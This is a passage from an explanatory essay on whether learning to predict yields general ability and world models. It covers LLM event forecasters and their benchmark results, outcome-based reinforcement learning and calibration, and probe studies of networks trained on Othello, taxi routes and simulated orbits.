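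In one terminal task, the model had to set up a mailing list, but the mail server rejected the list's address. Before the training, the model wrongly predicted that changing the delivery route would be enough, and it ran out of time. Afterward, it correctly predicted that the server would reject the address before checking the route, so it fixed the list of accepted addresses instead. The share of the model's explicit predictions in terminal tasks that came true rose from 69.9% to 78.3% after the training.

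These results support the idea that learning to predict consequences helps a system act, but the table probably overstates the benefit of prediction. The "before" model was an unfinished internal version. Qwen's standard model of the same size, which had no training in predicting environments, scored 65.4 on Claw-Eval and 47.9 on QwenClawBench, about the same as the "after" model. Ordinary training may therefore produce similar gains.

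The larger model can also serve as a practice environment for other agents. The researchers had it simulate web searches in invented worlds, including one in which 430 people had moved to Mars. The worlds could be fictional because the agent was learning how to search. An agent that practiced in these simulations scored 50.3 on WideSearch, compared with 45.6 for one that practiced with a real search engine. It did better partly because the simulator was instructed to leave full answers out of search summaries, which taught the agent to open the pages.

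Simulation worked less well when the model had too little information about the environment's starting state. Training agents in simulation to use outside tools lowered their scores on one test from 32.4 to 31.5 when the model lacked detailed instructions about that state and how to respond. With those instructions, scores rose to 36.1 instead. A developer can supply the contents of a database, but a forecaster of bread prices can't get a full list of private grain stores and ministers' intentions.

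### What each side predicts

If LeCun is right, language models will keep making basic physical mistakes however much text they learn from, and training on video and actions will correct them. The results of a 2025 benchmark fit the first prediction. According to Scientific American, models trained on images and text did little better than chance at telling different paths of motion apart. LeCun's case would be much weaker if later language models overcame such errors without learning from large amounts of video.

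Researchers who build on language models expect training in one kind of environment to improve performance in others, because the models have already learned so much from text. The result of the terminal experiment fits that prediction, while LeCun's argument gives no particular reason to expect it. Unlike LeCun or these researchers, Sutton predicts that systems that keep learning from their own actions will eventually overtake those that start with human knowledge and then stop learning.

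Zholus and colleagues also tested π0.5, a robot controller built on a language model that accepts images. It succeeded in 53% of attempts to pick up and place an object, about twice RoboJEPA's rate, but in only 5% of attempts to grasp one and none of the attempts to lift one. The researchers suspect that its training included few instructions containing the word "lift", since most of the recordings used in the final stage showed objects being picked up and placed. RoboJEPA was given a photograph of the goal, so its performance did not depend on the word. The systems differed in both their training and the form of their goals, so the comparison can't show which approach is better. It suggests that a controller can learn a common task without being able to do a simpler part of it on request.

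## Whether forecasting skill leads to general ability or comes from it

From 2024 to 2026, the best AI event forecasters mostly started as general models. Startups and hobbyists took language models that could already write software and summarize reports, and built programs around them to make them forecast. Some of these systems now rival the best human forecasters. If learning to forecast led to general ability, the best systems would probably have started as narrow programs and grown broader. Researchers have also begun to train language models further on forecasting questions, which gives some evidence on whether learning to forecast adds to general ability.

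### How a language-model forecaster works

A scaffold is the program around a language model that directs its searches, tools and steps. In Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, the British startup Mantic describes a scaffold with two phases. In the research phase, language models search for relevant information. If the question were whether the United States would attack Venezuela before 2026, they would look for news of a military buildup in the Caribbean, President Trump's statements and the health of Venezuela's economy. The scaffold then puts a summary of the research into a prompt for the model that makes the forecast.

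In the prediction phase, that model describes several scenarios, gives each a weight, and chooses a curve for when the event would happen in each one. The probability that the event happens by date d is

P(T ≤ d) = w₁F₁(d) + w₂F₂(d) + …

where T is the time of the event, wᵢ is the weight of scenario i, and Fᵢ(d) is the chance of the event by date d in that scenario. Suppose the model gives a weight of 0.3 to a scenario in which the president has already decided to attack, with a 70% chance of an attack before the deadline. It gives the other 0.7 to a scenario in which he only wants to apply pressure, with a 5% chance. The forecast is then 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.05, or 24.5%. The president's decision is part of the hidden state, and the scenarios are a crude way to represent it.

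Cassi AI, another startup, divides the work further. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, its system breaks a question into sub-questions and writes search queries for them. It retrieves recent material and filters out anything old or irrelevant. Several language models then make forecasts, and another analyzes their reasoning and produces the final probability.

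Much of the research behind a forecast consists of finding precedents. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the startup Preseen, estimates that a language model can do in half an hour research that would take the forecaster a week. Preseen's agent read election results in Amharic from documents published by Ethiopia's election board for one question, and followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel plans for another. The forecaster used to think that AI would struggle because it lacks people's tacit knowledge of how things tend to go, but now thinks that people often rely on judgment because they don't have time for the analysis. A machine can look up a base rate for almost every part of a forecast. If that is right, a system may need less common sense than a person to forecast equally well.

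Some forecasters are much simpler. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) describes the bots that Metaculus, a website where people forecast events, runs for comparison. Each bot searches the internet and gives a language model a prompt of about 30 lines. The prompt includes instructions to note how much time is left and what will happen if nothing changes, to sketch a scenario for each answer, and to give extra weight to the status quo. The bot makes five forecasts this way and combines them.

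Combining forecasts helps most when the forecasters make different mistakes. Mantic found that averaging forecasts from GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro helped little because they were so similar. Metaculus' *FutureEval* reports that winning bots used about 1.7 research sources on average, compared with 1.0 for the others. Most winners also adjusted their probabilities afterward to improve calibration and kept them within upper and lower limits.

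### How accurate these systems are

ForecastBench is a test that compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with some of the most accurate forecasting records. In 2024, leading language models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 scored about as well on it as the median forecast from a survey of people with little or no forecasting experience, and significantly worse than the superforecasters.

By July 2026, several systems had scores that were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters'. Cassi had the best score among them. If Cassi and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 41% of the time. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the test, concluded that AI had probably matched the superforecasters, but not that it had surpassed them.

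Half of ForecastBench's questions are about regularly published figures, such as share prices and economic statistics, and the other half come from prediction markets and forecasting websites. AI systems matched the superforecasters on the statistical questions in May. In July, Cassi's system became the first to rank above them on the market questions. The institute considers these a better test of human-like forecasting because they often require judgment about one-off events.

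Metaculus runs a separate series of tournaments called FutureEval, in which a team of ten professional forecasters competes with the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bots' scores for six seasons. On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is 100 × ln(b/h), where b and h are the probabilities that the bots and the human professionals gave to the actual outcome. A score of zero means that the two groups did equally well. The third column of the table converts each average score into the probability that the bots would have given an outcome if the professionals had given it 50%.

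| Season | Bots' average score | Bots' equivalent of 50% | Professionals significantly better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 44.7% | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 45.7% | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 41.9% | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | 40.9% | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 49.4% | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 49.9% | No |

The summer gap of 0.26 points is tiny compared with the variation between questions. If the two teams were equally good, a gap at least that large in either direction would appear about 94% of the time (p = 0.935). This doesn't prove they are equal. In spring, when the teams had 99 questions in common, the 95% confidence interval for the bots' score ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so the professionals could have been ahead by almost 5 points. In summer, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot individually.

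The Metaculus Cup is open to amateurs and professionals. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, an AI won it for the first time on 5 September 2026, and other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. The questions covered subjects such as oil prices, a hantavirus outbreak and limits on data centers. The Cup is weaker evidence than FutureEval because its human entrants are not necessarily the world's best. It also lasts only four months, so it does not test multi-year forecasts. Telling the Future compares such results to exhibition matches.

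Systems do much worse on some other tests. *FutureSim* (2026) replays world events from after the models' training data ends and gives the models new information at each step. The questions come from news documents, and a model has to maintain a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. The most accurate model got only 25% right, though this isn't comparable to accuracy on yes-or-no questions, where guessing gets 50%. The researchers regard their results as a lower bound, since better tools, scaffolds or sources could improve them. But the low score suggests that systems can judge a stated possibility well and still have trouble working out what the possibilities are.

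### The 2024 baseline and the market prices

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, rejected the claim of parity on ForecastBench. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the human scores come from a single round in July 2024, while the AI systems have kept improving and have answered different questions. To compare the two groups, the institute adjusts statistically for the questions' difficulty, but it admits that the adjustment grows less reliable over time. The superforecasters also worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although earlier experiments had found that teams do better than individuals. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that developers can enter many AI systems, which gives AI more chances to come out ahead.

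These are good objections to ForecastBench, but they mostly don't apply to FutureEval. Metaculus's professionals make new forecasts every season on the same questions as the bots, and can see and discuss each other's forecasts. In July 2026, Good Judgment itself praised Metaculus for keeping its human scores up to date, and noted that the professionals had always led by a large margin. They no longer did in the spring and summer results, which Metaculus published in September and December.

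Good Judgment's other main objection is that ForecastBench shows market prices to the systems it tests. For each market question, participants see the price from ten days before their forecasts are due. A price of 36 cents for a bet that pays a dollar means traders think the event has about a 36% chance. Good Judgment noted that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. A system that repeats the price is using the traders' knowledge of the world and may have little of its own.

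Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, worked out how much the price is worth. ForecastBench reports accuracy as 100 × (1 − √B), where B is a Brier score adjusted for the questions' difficulty, so higher is better. These are the scores on market questions in August 2026:

| Forecaster | Score |
|---|---|
| Someone who always says 50% | 50 |
| ForecastBench's basic models, without the price | 51.5 |
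| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Someone who copies the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi | 76.6 |

The basic models did hardly better than always guessing 50% when they weren't given the market price, and slightly worse than copying the price when they were. Of the 527 forecasters that Dominus tested, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market. None was significantly more accurate after Dominus corrected for the number of tests, a correction needed because a few of the 527 would look good by luck.

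But this doesn't show that the best systems merely copy market prices. Cassi's system has search tools and a scaffold, which the basic models lack. Cassi and the superforecasters were the only two to beat the market clearly (p = 0.004 and p = 0.017), in a test that wasn't corrected for the number of forecasters. Dominus thinks the uncorrected test is fair for these two because other people had singled them out before the analysis. The superforecasters' score depends on only 57 market questions, however. Like Cassi, the superforecasters had seen the market prices, and some mentioned them in their explanations. The comparison between the two is fair in that respect, but both scores exaggerate how much the forecasters worked out for themselves.

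Betting provides a little evidence. The startup FutureSearch bets on the prediction market Kalshi when its AI's forecast differs from the market price. According to the Hindustan Times, its stake of $100,000 grew by 6% between June and September 2026. This suggests that the forecasts reflected something the traders had missed, although a few months is a short record. Good Judgment describes a Financial Times test in which an AI system did no better than the market at forecasting the US central bank's interest-rate decisions. The system's explanations indicated that it relied heavily on market prices.

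### General ability came first

In March 2026, Mantic wrote that the most successful approach in forecasting tournaments had been to combine an off-the-shelf language model with a research scaffold designed for forecasting. As far as Mantic knew, the models' developers had not explicitly trained them to forecast. The scaffold supplies recent news and a procedure, while the language model supplies nearly all the background knowledge, such as what a central bank does or why a government might ban exports.

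Metaculus runs simple bots that use the same prompt with different models, so their scores show how much the model matters. In spring 2026, Wilson compared eight pairs of bots whose models differed only in how much they reasoned before answering. The bot that reasoned more did better in all eight pairs. With GPT-5.1, for example, the average score against other bots rose from 4.6 to 11.3. The extra reasoning was not designed for forecasting, and models also use it for mathematics and programming.

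Metaculus estimates that a good scaffold improves forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models, but found that no prompting strategy could bring a weaker model up to the level of the best ones. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* estimates that general assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind the specialized systems. A bot by Jeffrey Liang won the 2026 Metaculus Cup, beating four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them. Liang says he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. His win suggests that most of the skill does not come from years of work on forecasting software.

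Scaffolds seem to be getting more important. Metaculus's best simple bot came second out of 96 in the second quarter of 2025, but only 18th out of 173 in spring 2026. By then, the models had become better at using elaborate scaffolds, which is a general skill. An agent gains little from instructions to read web pages and run calculations if it can't do either reliably.

All this fits the view that forecasting skill comes from general ability. A year before *Tetlock Among the Machines*, its author wrote that language models might be the wrong tool for forecasting because they seemed bad at producing insights of their own. The author gave up that view partly because the models had begun to solve important open problems in mathematics, and progress in that very different field turned out to be a good guide to progress in forecasting.

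The tournament results count against the idea that forecasting events was the step that made these models general. They don't refute Sutskever's argument, since the models got much of their general ability from predicting text. They also don't show that a narrow forecaster could never become general, because the leading entrants didn't start as narrow forecasters. The Autocast models of 2022 also started with general text training and then trained on forecasting questions, but they remained far behind people. The main advantage of later systems was a much better language model.

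### How training on outcomes works

Forecasting could still improve a general model that already forecasts fairly well. Developers test this with reinforcement learning on outcomes. They choose a question whose answer is known but too recent to be in the model's training data. The model reasons about the question several times and gives a probability each time. The training program scores each attempt, then adjusts the model's parameters to make the kind of reasoning in the better attempts more likely and the kind in the worse ones less likely.

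Suppose a model forecasts four times whether bread prices will rise, giving probabilities of 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8. The reward is the negative Brier score. If prices rise, the rewards are −0.49, −0.25, −0.16 and −0.04, which average −0.235. The training program subtracts this average, leaving −0.255, −0.015, 0.075 and 0.195. It therefore most encourages the reasoning that led to 0.8 and most discourages the reasoning that led to 0.3. If prices don't rise, it does roughly the opposite. Over many similar questions, 60% of which turn out yes, these adjustments balance when the model gives a probability of 0.6.

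The most common version of this method also divides the results by how much the rewards vary within the group. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, proved that this can teach a model the wrong probabilities. If q(k) is the true chance of outcome k, and σ(k) is how much the rewards vary when k happens, a large group of attempts pushes the model toward probabilities proportional to

q(k) / σ(k)

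Suppose an event has a true chance of 90% and the model's forecasts are all close to 0.9. The rewards then vary about nine times as much when the event doesn't happen as when it does. Dividing by this variation (ignoring a small constant that prevents division by zero) shrinks what the model learns from the rare cases when the event doesn't happen, so training pushes its forecast toward about 99% instead of 90%. When Ye and colleagues tested training with and without this division, the division made the probabilities worse but hardly changed how often the model's top choice was right. A model's calibration can therefore change a lot while its ability to pick the right answer stays about the same.

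### Mantic's experiment

Mantic trained gpt-oss-120b, an openly available language model from OpenAI, on about 10,000 questions about whether an event would happen by a certain date. Another language model wrote the questions. Mantic did the research for each question in advance, so the training affected how the model used the research but not how it searched.

Mantic then tested the model on questions from Metaculus's tournament in the second quarter of 2025. The score for each question is 100 × (1 + log₂ p), where p is the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. Certainty in the right answer scores 100 and a forecast of 50% scores 0. Training raised the model's average from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above Gemini 3 Pro and the other leading general models. The gain is equivalent to raising the probability given to the actual outcome from about 65% to 69%. In the previous tournament,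 18.8% of such questions had turned out yes, and giving that probability every time would have scored 22.3, almost half of the trained model's score.

Without Mantic's research and forecasting tools, training improved the model by only 3 points instead of 7, and the trained model never reached the score that the untrained model got with them. In this experiment, good information and a structured way to forecast helped the model more than training did. Mantic suggests that the research and tools also help the model learn more from training. That is plausible, because a model without relevant facts can't learn much about how to weigh them.

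The outcomes of 10,000 yes-or-no questions contain at most 10,000 bits of information, roughly as much as one or two thousand words of English. That could teach a model to rely more on base rates or be less confident, but it is far too little to teach economics or history. The model also read research summaries during training, but the program rewarded it only for its forecasts. So most of the improvement probably came from the model making better use of what it already knew or had just read.

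Some of the gain may not be forecasting skill. The training questions covered August 2024 to December 2025, which includes the test period. Even if no question appeared in both sets, the model may have picked up hints about how 2025 turned out, such as that a certain negotiation had failed. Mantic sells forecasts, so it also had an interest in a good result.

The best combination of five forecasts that Mantic found included two from the trained model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. The trained model was about as accurate as the other three, but its errors were different. This suggests that training on outcomes can teach a somewhat different way of forecasting.

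### Better calibration and broader knowledge

A forecaster can improve by learning more about the world or by reporting probabilities that better fit what it already knows. Ye and colleagues proved that a forecaster's expected shortfall from the best possible score is the sum of two gaps. The information gap is the loss from missing relevant information that was available. The reporting gap is the loss from giving a probability that differs from the one supported by the evidence it found.

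The earlier example of ten years of bread prices shows the difference. The forecaster who knew that harvests matter had a Brier score of 0.20, and the one who said 0.6 every year scored 0.24. Now imagine a third forecaster, who knows nothing about harvests and says 0.9 every year. Their score is 0.33:

0.33 = 0.20 + 0.04 + 0.09

The 0.04 is the information gap and the 0.09 is the reporting gap. Training the forecaster to say 0.6 instead of 0.9 could remove the whole reporting gap, which is more than a quarter of their total error. But they would still know nothing about harvests, and they would be no better informed than before about wheat imports or farmers' incomes.

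Ye and colleagues tried to reduce both gaps by training a language model, GLM-4.5-Air, to search as well as forecast. The model could search dated news articles, read them and run calculations. It forecast each event on several dates before the outcome was known, so one outcome provided feedback on several forecasts. The training set had 1,028 events from the prediction market Polymarket, all later than the model's release. The test events came from March to May 2026, after the training period, so this experiment avoids the overlap in Mantic's experiment.

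Training raised accuracy on one test from 41.6% to 50.5% and reduced the Brier score, where lower is better, from 0.731 to 0.626. These questions can have many possible answers, and the score adds up the squared gaps between probability and outcome for all of them, so it tends to be higher than a score for yes-or-no questions. Before training, the model was right almost twice as often as random guessing, but its Brier score was only slightly better than the 0.771 from giving every answer the same probability. The model was probably much too confident when it was wrong, which left a large gap to close between its stated confidence and its actual accuracy.

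The researchers also had models make forecasts from articles that other models had collected, and found that training had improved both the search for evidence and the use of it. This is better evidence of a general gain than Mantic's result, because finding the right articles is useful for many tasks besides forecasting. But skill in finding knowledge is different from having a broader model of the world, and the researchers measured it only on forecasting questions.

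### Whether the gains carry over to other tasks

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, trained a model to forecast and tested it on other subjects. They used language models to turn about 248,000 news articles into 52,183 forecasting questions, most of which had a name or a place as the answer. One question was who would become Ukraine's prime minister in July 2025. The questions needed careful preparation because more than 40% of those selected gave away the answer in their own text, and training on such questions made a model worse at forecasting.

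The researchers trained OpenForecaster, a model with 8 billion parameters based on Alibaba's Qwen3. It gives its best answer and a probability q that the answer is right. It scores 1 − (1 − q)² if the answer is right and −q² if it is wrong, so it can always get 0 by giving a probability of 0. On a hard question where its best guess has a 10% chance of being right, its expected score is at most 0.01, so guessing earns barely more than not answering. A model trained on this score alone answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time. When the researchers added 1 point for every right answer, this fell to about 4%, and the model became more accurate.

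OpenForecaster had a better Brier score than gpt-oss-120b, a model 15 times its size, on 302 new questions from news sources that OpenForecaster had not trained on. It also became more consistent in its forecasts of events up to 2028. If a model gives a party a 70% chance of winning an election and a 50% chance of losing it, a trader could make a guaranteed profit by betting against both forecasts. The reported improvement was 44% on a measure based on such bets and 19% on another measure of consistency. Consistent probabilities are a sign of more careful reasoning, but they can still be inaccurate.

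OpenForecaster also became better calibrated on three tests unrelated to forecasting: SimpleQA, which asks short factual questions; MMLU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects; and GPQA-Diamond, which has hard science questions. A developer could use this to prevent many false answers, for example by having the model answer "I don't know" whenever its probability is below 10%. But the general improvement that Chandak and colleagues emphasize is in how well the model's probabilities match its accuracy. That wouldn't help a doctor who needs a diagnosis the model can't provide, although the doctor might see from a low probability that the diagnosis it gives shouldn't be trusted.

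The improvement also occurs outside forecasting. In a similar experiment in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), researchers trained a model on ordinary questions and rewarded it for both correct answers and well-calibrated confidence. Its calibration improved on other kinds of question too. Standard reinforcement learning, which rewards only correct answers, made calibration worse because it never penalizes a confident guess. The benefit therefore seems to come from scoring probabilities, whether or not the questions are about the future. Part of the benefit may only be the repair of damage from earlier training.

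Some skills did not carry over even from one kind of forecasting question to another. When Chandak and colleagues trained a model only on questions that asked for a name or place, it did not improve on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, so they had to add about 2,000 yes-or-no questions to the training set. This suggests that the model had learned, at least in part, how to handle a particular type of question, since a much better understanding of world events should improve both kinds of forecast.

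*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026), a survey of the field, recommends comparing this kind of training with an external calibrator, using the same model, data and computing budget. An external calibrator is a separate program that corrects a model's probabilities without changing the model, for example by turning every 90% into 80%. Many of the winning bots on Metaculus already use something similar. If a calibrator produced most of the same gain, there would be little reason to think the training had changed the model's knowledge of the world.

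Chandak and colleagues are more hopeful. They argue that a strong forecaster has to reason about uncertainty, look for new information efficiently and update its world model well, and that training on forecasts at a larger scale may improve all three abilities. Ye and colleagues' results give some support to the claim about looking for information. To test the rest, researchers would need to check whether a model trained on forecasts also gets better at tasks such as planning a project or diagnosing a patient, and whether it improves more than a model given the same amount of training on ordinary questions with calibrated rewards.

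## Whether accurate predictors learn the process behind the data

Researchers can't easily check whether learning to forecast has improved a model's picture of the world, because nobody knows the full process that produces election results, wars or bread prices. They therefore also study small worlds whose rules they know exactly, such as board games and simulated solar systems. They train a network to predict what comes next and then test whether it has learned the rules. Most of these networks are narrow in both task and training, so they are more like the bread-price trend line than a modern language model.

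### The Othello experiments

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change color. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a network on the move lists of 20 million games of random legal play. The training data did not include the board or the rules, and each square was represented by an arbitrary symbol. The network's top prediction for the next move was illegal 93% of the time before training and 0.01% of the time after.

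Memorizing games can't explain this. The researchers trained another network without any games that began with a particular opening move, which removed a quarter of all possible games. That network's top prediction was still illegal only 0.02% of the time.

They then used probes to look for a representation of the board inside the network. A probe is a small separate program that learns to infer a fact from a network's internal activity, in this case whether a square is black, white or empty. Linear probes, which only take weighted sums of the activity, got at least 20% of squares wrong, not much better than the 27% on an untrained network. More complex probes got as few as 1.7% wrong, compared with about 25% on an untrained network.

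One objection to using a complex probe is that the probe itself may be calculating the board. The moves determine the board, so a powerful enough probe could calculate it from little more than a record of the moves. Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg largely answered this objection in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023). They found that a linear probe works very well if it looks for "mine" and "theirs" instead of black and white, where "mine" means the discs of the player about to move. A disc is black if it is "mine" on black's turn or "theirs" on white's turn, and a linear probe can't express that combination because it only computes a weighted sum.

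Even a good score means little without knowing how much of the board is easy to guess. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, estimated this by giving a program the moves but no information about which discs had changed color. It still got about 80% of squares right. The linear probe for black and white got only 74% right on the original network, so it showed nothing beyond where the discs had been placed. The linear probe for "mine" and "theirs" got 98.6%. Garg measures the share of the remaining gap that a probe closes:

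(probe − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The result for this version of the task is 92%, compared with a baseline of about 81%. The network had therefore kept track of nearly all the color changes.

A probe may detect information in a network that has no effect on the network's output. Li and colleagues tested this by changing the network's internal activity until the probe's output changed for one disc, then checking the moves the network predicted. Those predictions contained an average of 0.12 errors for the altered board, compared with 2.68 if the change had had no effect. The method worked even for boards that could never occur in a real game, with 0.06 errors instead of 2.59. This is the strongest part of the study because it shows that the network used its internal representation of the board to predict moves.

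In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello and concluded that all of them had learned the board's layout. The result does not seem to depend on any one network's design.

The experiments leave open how the network updates the board. It might apply the general rule about trapped discs or rely on many separate tricks for particular squares and situations. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) argues that reading the board from the network reveals little about which of these it does. The paper also reports that the original network's top choice is nearly always legal, but the total probability it gives to illegal moves rises during the game and reaches 7.1% by move 58, which matters to anyone using the network as a forecaster.

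### A map that fails on detours

A network can encode a state that researchers can read, yet use that state inconsistently. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) begins by showing why legal predictions are weak evidence of a world model. Its example is an imagined version of Connect Four with 1,000 rows and seven columns, in which players may drop a disc into any column that isn't full. A program that always gives each column the same probability uses no information about the board, but it predicts a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

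They then trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. One network, trained on the shortest routes, found the true shortest route for 97% of new trips. A linear probe could read the taxi's current intersection from the network's activity 91% of the time. Two different routes to the same corner, with the same destination ahead, should allow the same turns afterward, but the network scored only 0.10 out of 1 on a test of this. When the researchers replaced 1% of its turns with random legal ones, the share of trips it completed validly fell from 99% to 69%. The share fell to 8% when they replaced 10%.

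A network trained on random drives did much better, completing 97% of trips even when half its turns were replaced. But it scored only 0.50 on the test of routes to the same corner, and the street map that the researchers reconstructed from its directions included impossible streets. Similarly, in Othello, a network trained on random games mostly gave the same predictions for different openings that led to the same board, while one trained on championship games mostly did not.

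This makes it harder to learn how the world works from historical records. Taxi drivers avoid bad routes and Othello champions avoid bad moves, so their records contain few examples of what happens after a bad choice. News archives are more like championship games than games of random moves, because governments and companies usually act for a reason.

### How the inductive bias probe works

The same group then developed a test that does not require looking inside the network, described in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025). A few examples never determine a rule, so any learner has to guess how to extend them. The guesses it tends to make are its inductive bias. If a system has learned the state of some world, how it extends new examples should depend on that state.

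Their simplest world is a line of five positions. A marker starts at position 1 and can move right, move left or stay. The inputs "right" and "right, right, left" look different but both end at position 2, so they share a state. The experimenters give each position a random label of 0 or 1, then train the network further on 100 sequences, each paired with the label of its final position. Suppose position 2 gets the label 1, and these sequences include "right" but not "right, right, left". If the network has learned to represent positions, it should also give 1 to "right, right, left". A network that relies on surface features, such as the last move, may give 0.

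One such guess could be luck, so the researchers repeated the procedure with 100 random sets of labels. They measured two things:

- Respecting state is how often the network gives the same label to two inputs that share a state.
- Distinguishing state is how often it gives different labels to two inputs with different states.

Both are necessary, since a network that gives every input the same label would respect state perfectly. The table shows scores for the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and the LSTM, an older design that reads a sequence one step at a time and keeps a running summary. A score of 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

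| Network | Line: respecting | Line: distinguishing | Othello: respecting | Othello: distinguishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, no earlier training | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer, trained to predict moves | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| LSTM, no earlier training | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| LSTM, trained to predict moves | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

Every trained network predicted legal moves on the line 100% of the time, and in Othello more than 99% of the time. But learning to predict Othello moves made the transformer no better at treating identical boards alike and worse at telling different boards apart. On the line, scores on these two measures were high with two positions and fell as the researchers added more.

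Vafa and colleagues suggest that the networks group inputs by their legal next moves. Many different Othello boards allow the same next moves, and training a network to predict the next move does little to make it distinguish them. When the researchers trained networks to reconstruct the whole board, the results were often wrong but still allowed the right set of moves. The transformer was also more likely to confuse two different boards if they had the same legal moves.

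The Othello result is limited because the inputs were 210 orderings of a single ten-move opening, a tiny part of the game. In a separate test, the researchers trained networks to identify which color had more discs on the board. The transformer was 95.6% accurate if it had first learned to predict moves, and 75.4% accurate if it had not. Learning to predict moves had therefore taught it something useful about boards, even though it did not extend a few arbitrary labels in the way the first test required.

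### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

Johannes Kepler described planets' orbits as ellipses, which was enough to predict where the planets would be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of force that also applied to many other things. Vafa and colleagues asked whether a network could learn Newton's law by predicting orbits. They simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict each planet's next position. Its average squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming the planet would stay still.

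The state of this world consists of the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. In the inductive bias probe, the network often made similar predictions for systems in very different states, and different predictions for systems in similar states. The researchers then trained the network further to predict the force on each planet. For our own solar system, they gave it 1% of the true forces, and it predicted the rest poorly.

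To find out what law the predictions implied, they used symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. The true law is

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. For five samples of simulated solar systems, the search returned five different formulas, all of them nonsense. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), in which distance plays no part. A simple method that received the true state instead of the planets' tracks recovered Newton's law from all five samples.

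That comparison was a little unfair, because a small planet's mass hardly affects its orbit and so could not be inferred from the motion. The researchers partly compensated by giving the network two true force values from each test system. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, whose motions do reveal their masses, and the implied law was still wrong. The disagreement between samples suggests that no simple law fitted the network's predictions, not that the network had learned five false theories of gravity, since a search for a formula always returns something.

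### Liu and colleagues' reply

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) argues that the experiment failed largely because of how it represented space. It divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate symbol, much as a language model treats words. At the start of training, neighboring bins were no more alike to the network than bins on opposite sides of the solar system, so the network had to learn from the data which bins were close together.

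The network learned this only roughly. When Liu and colleagues used linear probes to recover the coordinates from its representations of the bins, the fit had an R² of 0.86, where 1 is a perfect fit and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. At that quality, a circular orbit turned into four fuzzy clouds, so the network didn't represent distances accurately enough to apply a law that depends on them.

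Fewer, wider bins gave a better map. In experiments with simple waves, the error in the map followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 · V^1.33 / D^1.15

where V is the number of bins and D is the amount of training data. Doubling the number of bins therefore requires about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good. But wide bins also make predictions less precise.

The other option is to give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers, so that it doesn't have to learn the map. Vafa and colleagues had found that this worked less well. Liu and colleagues traced the problem to small errors that build up when a network predicts from its own earlier predictions, until the planet falls into the sun or flies away. They fixed it by adding random noise to the past positions during training, which trains the network to handle slightly wrong inputs. With the right amount of noise, this version predicted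 better than the best version with bins, whatever the amount of data.

The network still did not learn Newton's law. With 100 past positions as input, linear probes recovered the shape of the planet's ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998), but recovered the force less well (about 0.9). The network seemed to fit an ellipse to the past positions, consistent with Kepler's description of orbits, and continue along the curve.

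The researchers then let the network see only the two most recent positions. Over a short time step Δt, Newton's laws give the next position as approximately

next ≈ 2 × current − previous + acceleration × Δt²

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line at the same speed, and the last term adds the bend caused by gravity. A network given only two positions has too little history to trace an ellipse directly, so it has to calculate the bend. In this version, R² for the force rose to about 0.999, while R² for the shape of the ellipse fell to about 0.9.

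### Whether the reply vindicates predictive training

Liu and colleagues showed that a standard transformer, trained only to predict, can come to represent a physical force without being given it. The earlier failure was therefore not a general limit of predictive training. Two of their three changes required no knowledge of gravity, only the assumptions that nearby places are similar and that measurements contain errors, which are reasonable in almost any physical problem.

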